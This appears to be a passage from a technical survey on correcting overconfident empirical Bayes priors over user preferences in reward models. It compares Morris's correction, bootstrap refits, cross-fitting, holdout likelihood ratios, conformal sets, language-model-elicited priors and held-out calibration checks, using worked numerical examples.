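Choosing which features matter can produce a more lasting disagreement. Petrone and colleagues mention variable selection, the subject of a 2010 paper by Scott and Berger, as a common use of plug-in priors. Suppose each of ten features of an answer, such as its length or tone, matters to a user with unknown probability p, and the user's choices are half as likely if a given feature matters as if it doesn't. Maximizing the marginal likelihood sets p to zero, so the plug-in posterior is certain that none of the ten matters, and an assistant using it would never ask this user about any of them. With a flat hyperprior on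 p, each feature has a 10% chance of mattering, and there is a 50% chance that at least one does.

### The cost for a large reward model

Morris's correction requires almost no computation, but it covers only a single taste with a normal prior. For several tastes, a developer can apply the same reasoning with matrices. The developer estimates how uncertain the hyperparameters are from the curvature of the marginal likelihood at its peak, calculates how much each hyperparameter moves a person's estimate, and adds the resulting variance to the plug-in variance. This approximation fails when the peak is at a variance of zero, because the curve may still be sloping there and its curvature gives little information about which values are plausible.

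Morris and Lysy describe a remedy that takes little computation, called adjustment for density maximization. It maximizes A times the likelihood instead of the likelihood alone. Since that product is zero at A = 0, the estimate is always above zero. For the ten people, it raises the fitted A from 1 to 1.88 and the weight from 0.50 to 0.65, somewhat above the 0.61 from the full calculation. If their squared measurements had added up to only 8, it would set A to 0.64, while maximizing the marginal likelihood would set it to 0. In the groups of 4, 10 and 20, intervals based on this method never had coverage noticeably below 95%.

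The bootstrap requires one refit per simulated dataset. Refitting a whole reward model a thousand times would take a thousand times the compute of training it once, which is infeasible for a large model. Developers can instead freeze the network and refit only the prior over each user's weights. With ten weights per user, a normal prior has 65 hyperparameters, and refitting it a thousand times takes little compute. The refits are also independent, so they can run in parallel.

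Efron shows that the same refits can yield a hierarchical posterior. The method weights each refit in proportion to the hyperprior times the likelihood of the real data under the refitted hyperparameters, divided by the probability that the simulation would produce that refit. The weighted average approximates the full Bayesian answer. The gene study used 4,000 refits. The method needs a fairly uninformative hyperprior, because one that favors hyperparameters far from the fitted ones would put nearly all the weight on a few refits.

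The simulation that Rossi and Allenby use for consumer surveys is another option when the network is frozen. With 1,000 users, each round draws 10,000 individual weights and 65 hyperparameters, and the simulation usually takes thousands of rounds. This is practical for an overnight job, but not for an assistant that has to update after every answer. Such an assistant could store a few hundred draws of the hyperparameters, calculate the user's posterior under each, and average the posteriors.

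Freezing the network treats its shared reward functions as known, so the posterior leaves out uncertainty about them. Including that uncertainty exactly is impractical, because a normal distribution over a billion weights would need a covariance matrix with 10¹⁸ entries. The active learning methods in the previous section account for uncertainty in only the last layer or a small subspace. Training several networks on different random samples of people is closer to a bootstrap of the whole model. Sampling comparisons instead would understate the uncertainty, because many comparisons come from the same person. With only five networks, the variance among them is a rough estimate, typically off by about 70%.

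### Errors that these corrections leave in place

All of these methods measure uncertainty within an assumed family of priors. Morris warns that if the family doesn't include a distribution that fits the actual values, the claims about coverage no longer hold. In the population where 85% of users are indifferent to brevity and 15% care a lot, a normal prior is wrong but its variance is easy to estimate. With a million users, Morris's extra term is about two millionths of [z(1 − B)]², and the interval still covers only 11% of the users who care. The bootstrap simulates new users from the fitted normal prior, so it never reproduces the split between indifferent users and those who care a lot. Robust intervals address this error on average, and a hierarchical model can do so only if its family includes priors with the right shape.

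These corrections also have trouble with preferences that choices can't identify. If a system assumes a rationality parameter of 1, its bootstrap simulates every dataset with that value, and the refits will agree closely on rewards that may be twice their true size. Hierarchical Bayes can also put a prior on the rationality parameter, which widens the posterior, but how much it widens depends only on that prior.

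## Corrections that separate, replace or check the data behind the prior

The corrections in the previous section keep everyone's data and widen the posteriors. A developer can also change which data the prior comes from, or test the posterior on data not used to fit it. Some of these methods catch errors that widening the posterior does not fix. Estimating the prior from separate data avoids using the same data twice, but does little to reduce overconfidence.

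### Keeping people out of their own prior

Sample splitting fits the prior to one group of people and updates it only on the rest. Leave-one-out fitting fits a separate prior for each person, using everyone else's data. Cross-fitting divides people into several folds and gives each fold a prior fitted to the others, so everyone gets an estimate based on a prior that their own data didn't influence.

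The table shows the results of applying these methods to the ten-person example, with the mean known to be 0 and A fitted by marginal likelihood. Each of the two folds contains every other person from the ordered list of measurements. The coverage figures are averages over many groups whose true A is 1.

| How the system fits the prior | People behind each prior | Estimate for the person at 2.7 | Standard deviation | Average coverage of 95% intervals |
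|---|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone | 10 | 1.35 | 0.71 | 79% |
| Leave-one-out | 9 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 77% |
| Cross-fitting, two folds | 5 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 68% |

Separation removes a person's influence on their own prior, but it lowers coverage because each prior is estimated from fewer people and the system still treats it as known. The result also depends on the split. There are 126 ways to choose the five people whose data determine the prior for the person at 2.7. In 36 of them the fitted variance is zero, so the system assigns probability 1 to this person's taste being 0.

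Leave-one-out fitting also moves the uncertainty in the wrong direction. The unusual person, at 2.7, gets a standard deviation of 0.54, while the person at 0.3 gets 0.74, because removing an extreme measurement makes the remaining people look more alike. Morris's correction gives the unusual person the wider interval.

Separation is more useful when the prior is flexible. The earlier network memorised all ten measurements from people's profiles. If the profiles contain no real information, its prediction for a person left out of the fit is about as accurate as copying somebody else's measurement. Its squared error then averages 4, while the fitted prior implies an average of 1. This discrepancy does not show up in the marginal likelihood of the fitting data.

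The developer has to split the data by person. A random split of comparisons puts most people in both parts, and the reference and target sets in VRF divide each user's answers rather than the users. Freezing a reward model's network and cross-fitting only the prior over users' weights has a similar problem, because the frozen network was already trained on data from the people the developer meant to leave out. Retraining the network for each fold fixes this, but with five folds it takes roughly four times the compute of a single training run.

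### Holdout likelihood ratios

Separation can also support a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior being right. Nguyen and Gupta (2023), in *Finite sample inference for empirical Bayesian methods*, fit the prior to everyone except person i and compare two probabilities of that person's data:

R(θ) = p(y_i | prior fitted to the others) / p(y_i | θ)

The 95% confidence set contains every taste θ for which R(θ) is at most 20. To see why this works, average R over the noise at the person's true taste:

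∫ [p̂(y) / p(y | θ)] p(y | θ) dy = ∫ p̂(y) dy = 1,

where p̂ is the marginal distribution under the fitted prior. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most one time in twenty. The step fails if y_i helped to fit p̂, because p̂ would then change with y and need not integrate to 1.

This guarantee holds for any number of people and any fitted prior, however poor. It also applies to each person separately, including unusual people for whom a method with good average coverage can fail. But it requires a correct model of how answers depend on tastes.

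The price is width. With normal noise and a prior centered on 0, the set contains every θ for which

(y_i − θ)² ≤ 2 log 20 + log(1 + A) + y_i² / (1 + A).

For the person at 2.7, the other nine people give A = 0.41 and an interval from −0.7 to 6.1. The raw measurement alone gives an interval from 0.7 to 4.7. The raw interval is always narrower here, because it allows a squared distance of only 3.84 from the measurement, while the group-based interval allows at least 2 log 20, or 5.99. A developer with normal measurements would therefore do better to ignore the group.

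In simulations by Nguyen and Gupta, which included groups of ten, nominal 95% sets contained the true value in at least 99.9% of trials. The sets were about twice as wide as empirical Bayes intervals with a correction like Morris's. The paper's formula counts the log(1 + A) term twice, so its reported widths are somewhat too large. The formula above gives a width ratio of about 2.0 when A is 1 and 1.7 when A is 25 or 100.

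The method makes more sense for data without a simple exact interval, such as a few choices that each involve several tastes, but it is still cautious. Suppose someone picks the brief answer three times out of three, and the prior estimated from other people's data is standard normal. The set then contains every taste for brevity above −1.3, with no upper limit, because a guarantee that holds for every possible person can't rule out extreme tastes on the grounds that they are rare.

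Nguyen and Gupta adapted the idea from *Universal Inference* (2019), which builds confidence sets for a shared quantity by estimating it on one part of the data and computing likelihoods on the other. A developer could build such a set for the group mean. A typical 95% set for the mean of one taste is about twice as wide as the usual interval, based on the formula in *Gaussian Universal Likelihood Ratio Testing* (2021). *PHYSTAT Informal Review* (2024) recommends averaging the likelihood ratio over many random splits, which preserves the coverage guarantee and keeps the result from depending on a single split. *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* (2025) describes such sets as extremely conservative and warns that the guarantee doesn't generally hold if the model is wrong.

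### Conformal sets for hidden preferences

Conformal prediction also separates data. It fits a model on one part, measures the model's errors on another, and uses those errors to set the width of its prediction sets. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, a 95% set contains the outcome at least 95% of the time on average. But calibration requires observed outcomes, and preferences can't be observed directly.

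*Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) avoids this problem with LatentCP, a method that needs no prior. It first builds a conformal set that misses the response with probability at most γ. For each possible value of the hidden parameter, it then calculates the probability that the value would produce a response outside the set, and it keeps the values for which this probability is at most γ/α. For the true value, this probability is at most γ on average, so it exceeds γ/α at most a fraction α of the time, which gives coverage of at least 1 − α.

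This method uses no prior, so a wrong prior can't distort the set. If two combinations of reward gap and rationality parameter predict the same choices, those choices can't distinguish them, and the set keeps both or neither. Zheng and colleagues report that LatentCP kept its stated coverage in simulations where empirical Bayes methods could fall well short. However, the set uses only what the system knows before the new response, so a user's earlier answers help only if the fitted model takes them as input.

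Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the method to reward differences between answers in *LatentCP-DPO*. They fit a language model to one part of the labelled comparisons and calibrate on another. They then train a new model on unlabelled prompts against the worst case among the plausible rewards.

A single choice provides little information for such a set. Suppose α is 10% and γ is 5%. If the conformal set contains only the brief answer, the method keeps every reward gap that gives the brief answer a probability of at least 50%. This shows which answer is better but not by how much. If people pick the brief answer 73% of the time, the conformal set will often have to contain both answers, in which case the method rules out no reward gaps.

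The coverage theorem also shows how much a wrong choice model matters. Let Δ be the average gap between the real choice probabilities and the model's, measured by total variation distance. The chance of missing the true rewards is at most

α(1 + Δ/γ).

With the same α and γ, an average gap of five percentage points raises the bound from 10% to 20%. On a dataset of ranked chatbot answers, the model predicted pairwise preferences about as accurately as one trained the ordinary way (66.6% compared with 66.5%), and its conformal sets were 2.8% smaller. The paper also proves that pessimism about rewards can cause a bias that more unlabelled data doesn't remove.

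*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) puts conformal intervals around a reward model's scores while a language model trains on those scores. The intervals' coverage guarantee assumes that new answers are exchangeable with the calibration answers. Training makes that assumption less plausible because it shifts the language model's answers, often toward ones the reward model overrates.

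### Earlier surveys and uniform priors

A developer can also take the prior from data that don't come from the current users, such as an earlier survey. This avoids using anyone's answers twice, but the prior is still an estimate, and the population may have changed since the survey. In the ten-person model, if the survey gets A = 1 right but its mean is off by 1, the expected squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and the coverage of 95% intervals falls to 89%. If the mean is off by more than 1.4, the raw measurements alone have a lower expected squared error.

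A uniform prior, which treats every taste as equally likely, may not avoid these problems because its predictions depend on the scale on which it is uniform. Suppose someone chooses the brief answer three times out of three. A prior that is uniform on the probability of choosing the brief answer then gives an 80% probability of another brief choice. A prior that is uniform on the reward gap between −10 and 10 gives a 96% probability, along with an 81% chance that the gap exceeds 3. Without those limits, the posterior from the second prior would be improper.

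Even a prior centered on no preference can favor some options. One of the tests below uses choices among train, car and a proposed high-speed line called Swissmetro. A zero-centered normal prior correctly predicted 25.8% of these choices, while guessing would get 35%. Averaging over all possible tastes favored options with extreme prices or travel times.

### Asking a language model for the prior

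Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so several researchers have used them to generate priors. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, prompt a model for estimates in units it can reason about, such as how many Swiss francs a rail passenger would pay to save an hour. They convert these estimates into the mean of a normal prior over the person's tastes, with a fixed standard deviation, then apply Bayesian updates as the person makes choices.

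The next table shows accuracy before the system had seen any choices from the 100 test users in each dataset. The survey prior comes from a hierarchical model fitted to all the other respondents, between 284 and 1,204 people depending on the dataset. The last column shows how many people must be surveyed for the survey prior to beat the language model's prior on log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions.

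| Choice | Zero-centered prior | Language model's prior | Survey prior | People needed to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 10 |
| London trips | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% | 18 |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% | 7 |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% | 6 |
| Electric cars | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 18 |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% | 38 |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 12 |

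The language model's prior is therefore about as useful as one fitted to a small survey. On most of the datasets, it was nearly as useful without the description of the user, so its value came more from general knowledge about cars or train journeys than from knowledge about the individual. For Chinese car buyers, the prior improved accuracy, but its log-loss was no better than the zero-centered prior's. It still beat priors fitted to fewer than about six people, because those were badly overconfident.

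Language models are much worse at stating how unsure they are. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen the model's stated ranges about 16-fold before the prior learned from choices as quickly as one with a fixed standard deviation. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 95% intervals on statistics about health, personality and jobs. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Conformal recalibration brought coverage close to 95% for most models, but it requires some questions with known answers.

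Asking a language model for the prior repeatedly doesn't help much either. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) tested language-model priors on regression problems and found that errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded questions and models from different companies. Suppose 20 answers have errors with a correlation of 0.95. Averaging them reduces the typical error by about 2%, but a system that treats them as independent cuts its stated standard deviation by 78%. That system counts the same evidence many times, even though it uses each person's choices only once.

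On 18 outside problems with 20 data points each, the language model's prior clearly beat the best conventional prior on six and was more than 5% worse on four, in one case by 57%. Zou and Liu found two ways to reduce these losses. The first uses the language model only for the prior's center and fits the variance to the data, which is empirical Bayes again, with shrinkage toward the language model's guess. In one test, this cut the harm from a badly placed center about fourfold. The second mixes the language model's prior with a conventional one, weighting each by how well it explains the data. The mixture's error stayed within 7.5% of the best option's on every outside test.

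### Has the language model seen the answers?

All seven datasets in *Agentic-Priors* are public, and Arcanjo and colleagues report no test of memorisation. If the language model learned from the survey data or from papers about them, its prior may already contain the test users' choices.

A model that has memorized the average willingness to pay in a survey of a thousand people gives each respondent about as much influence on their own prior as ordinary empirical Bayes does, so this should have little effect on the posterior. The effect would be large if the model had memorized individual respondents' answers. The larger concern is evaluation, because a prior that partly reproduces a published survey will look better than it would for a new product nobody has studied.

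Zou and Liu ran several tests for this, though on regression problems rather than preferences. When they removed the variable names, the language models mostly gave priors centered at zero, so the useful knowledge came from the names. They also tested a model on New York house sales from May and June 2026, after its training data ended. With 20 sales, its prior still reduced prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best conventional prior. Memory of those sales can't explain the improvement, but memory of older published findings about what makes houses expensive could. A preference researcher could copy the test by surveying people about a new product.

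### Letting people judge the hypotheses

Neural networks also have a built-in prior, because their design and training make some patterns easier to learn than others. If every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, a network may learn to identify huskies by the snow. A person would find that rule absurd, even without knowing what a husky looks like.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed replacing the network's prior with people's judgement. The proposal goes by the names "learning the prior" and "imitative generalisation". It searches for a written hypothesis z that maximises

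log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

People judge how plausible a hypothesis z is and predict the answer y to each question x, assuming z is true. Since they can't do this for millions of cases, networks learn to imitate their judgements. People then use the best hypothesis to answer a sample of new questions, and another network learns to imitate those answers. That network only has to handle questions like the ones people answered, so its built-in prior matters less.

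For preferences, z might be the hypothesis that people want brief answers to routine questions and detailed answers about contracts. A rival hypothesis might be that their choices depend on the number of letters in the first word. If the rival makes the observed choices eight times as probable but people find it a thousand times less plausible, the objective selects the first hypothesis.

The proposal is meant to correct a prior that has the wrong form. It doesn't by itself account for uncertainty, because the search selects a single z, much as a plug-in posterior uses a single value of A. Christiano replies that z can express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for a quantity. The judges must also assess z's plausibility without using the same choices, or those choices count twice.

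The size of z is a harder problem. To compete with a large network, z may have to contain about as much information as the network's weights, which is too much for anyone to read. Christiano suggested that AI systems could help, for example by debating z in front of a human judge, but the judgement would then depend on the debate working. Judging small parts of z separately isn't enough, because the probability that they are all true depends on how they are related. If a thousand claims are independent and each is 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only 0.004%.

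Even if you know how likely each pair of claims is to be true together, you can't always work out how likely all the claims are to be true together. For example, when a fair four-sided die is rolled, any two of the claims "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3" are both true a quarter of the time, but all three are never true. If the third claim is "1" instead, any two are still both true a quarter of the time, but so are all three.

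Searching over hypotheses may also be much harder than training a network directly, and imitating people on typical questions doesn't rule out rare, serious failures. For preferences, people's sense of what others plausibly want may reflect stereotypes, in which case the method would replace a network's strange prior with a familiar but mistaken one.

### Why checks on the fitting data are too lenient

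A developer can check a prior from any source by asking whether the model would produce data like those observed. Posterior predictive checks do this by simulation, but they use the observed data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. Bayarri and Berger argued in 2000 that this makes the checks too likely to pass a poorly fitting model.

Suppose the person at 2.7 in the ten-person example had measured at 6 instead. Under a normal prior fitted to the other nine, with the uncertainty in that fit included, a group of ten would contain a measurement this extreme less than 1% of the time. Including the 6 in the fit widens the prior, raising A to 3.9, and a group of ten then reaches 6 about 6% of the time. A posterior predictive check with a flat hyperprior on A also allows for even larger values of A, which raises the probability to about a quarter, so the outlier looks ordinary.

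Letting an extreme measurement widen the prior improved the estimates in an earlier section, but it weakens the check. Bayarri and Berger proposed removing the tested feature's information from the posterior before the comparison. Leaving out the person being tested is simpler and gives much of the same benefit.

The fit forces some features to match, as it did with the means and variances that Revelt and Train compared, so those features can't fail the check. The largest measurement is a better feature to check.

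### Held-out calibration, by person and by group

Held-out choices give a fairer test than the choices used to fit the prior. If they come from people the system has never seen, they test the prior itself. Later choices from known users test those users' posteriors, but the prior may still have overfitted to them. A developer can test both by leaving some people out of the fit entirely, updating on a few of their answers and predicting the rest.

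These tests are not very sensitive to overconfidence about tastes. In the ten-person example with A = 1, James–Stein estimates have an average squared error of 0.60, while the stated variance averages 0.50. A new measurement has a noise variance of 1, so the squared error in predicting it averages 1.60, while the stated variance implies 1.50. This difference would reach two standard errors only with about 1,800 held-out measurements, and a single choice carries even less information than a measurement. Simulations with known tastes detect this overconfidence better.

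Held-out data are much better at exposing groups with unusual tastes. The pooled prior for lawyers and other users, for example, had 94% coverage on average but only 57% for lawyers. The squared error in predicting a new measurement for a lawyer averages 2.49, compared with the 1.38 that the system predicts. Data from twenty lawyers would usually be enough to reveal this gap, provided the developer knows which users are lawyers.

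One person's choices are usually too few to check the system's predictions for that person. If the system predicts 20 choices with 73% probability each, the share it gets right has a standard error of about ten percentage points, even when those probabilities are correct. Conformal methods have the same limit. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that applied papers sometimes describe conformal sets as individualised, although their coverage is an average over cases.

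Coverage for known groups is a more realistic goal. When groups don't overlap, the simplest method calibrates each one separately. A 95% prediction set then needs at least 19 calibration cases from the group, because with fewer the set must include every possible outcome. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends conformal methods to overlapping groups.

### Simulated people and alternative priors

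Simulation-based calibration tests whether a system computes the posterior its model implies. The developer draws hyperparameters from the hyperprior, uses them to simulate tastes and choices from the model, and runs the system on the simulated choices. The developer then ranks each simulated taste among draws from the system's posterior for it. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common.

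Testing the system on simulated people who obey its assumptions exposes programming errors, poor approximations and fitted priors that the system treats as known. For example, with ten people and a true A of 1, about 21% of true tastes would fall outside the plug-in posterior's central 95% interval, which is easy to see in a few hundred simulations. The test can't reveal a wrong prior or a wrong model of choice, because the simulated people fit both. To test for those errors, the developer has to simulate people who break the assumptions, such as a population where 85% are indifferent and the rest care a lot.

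A sensitivity check reruns the analysis on the real data with other reasonable priors. With the three values of A tried earlier, estimates for the person at 2.7 ranged from 0.54 to 2.16, and more answers from that person would narrow the range. If an estimate stays sensitive to the prior however much data the system collects, the choices probably don't identify it, as with reward gaps and the rationality parameter. The check shows how much the estimate depends on the prior but not which prior is right, and priors that share a mistake can lead to the same wrong answer.

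It can also show which part of a prior needs work. Arcanjo and colleagues swapped the spreads of the language model's prior and the survey prior but kept their means. Before users made any choices, the swap changed the accuracy of the language model's prior by at most about two percentage points, so its disadvantage came from the mean. After eleven credit-card choices, the language model's prior reached 70.9% accuracy with its own spread and 77.5% with the survey's, close to the full survey prior's 77.9%. By then the users' choices had largely corrected the mean, and the spread had determined how quickly the system learned from those choices.
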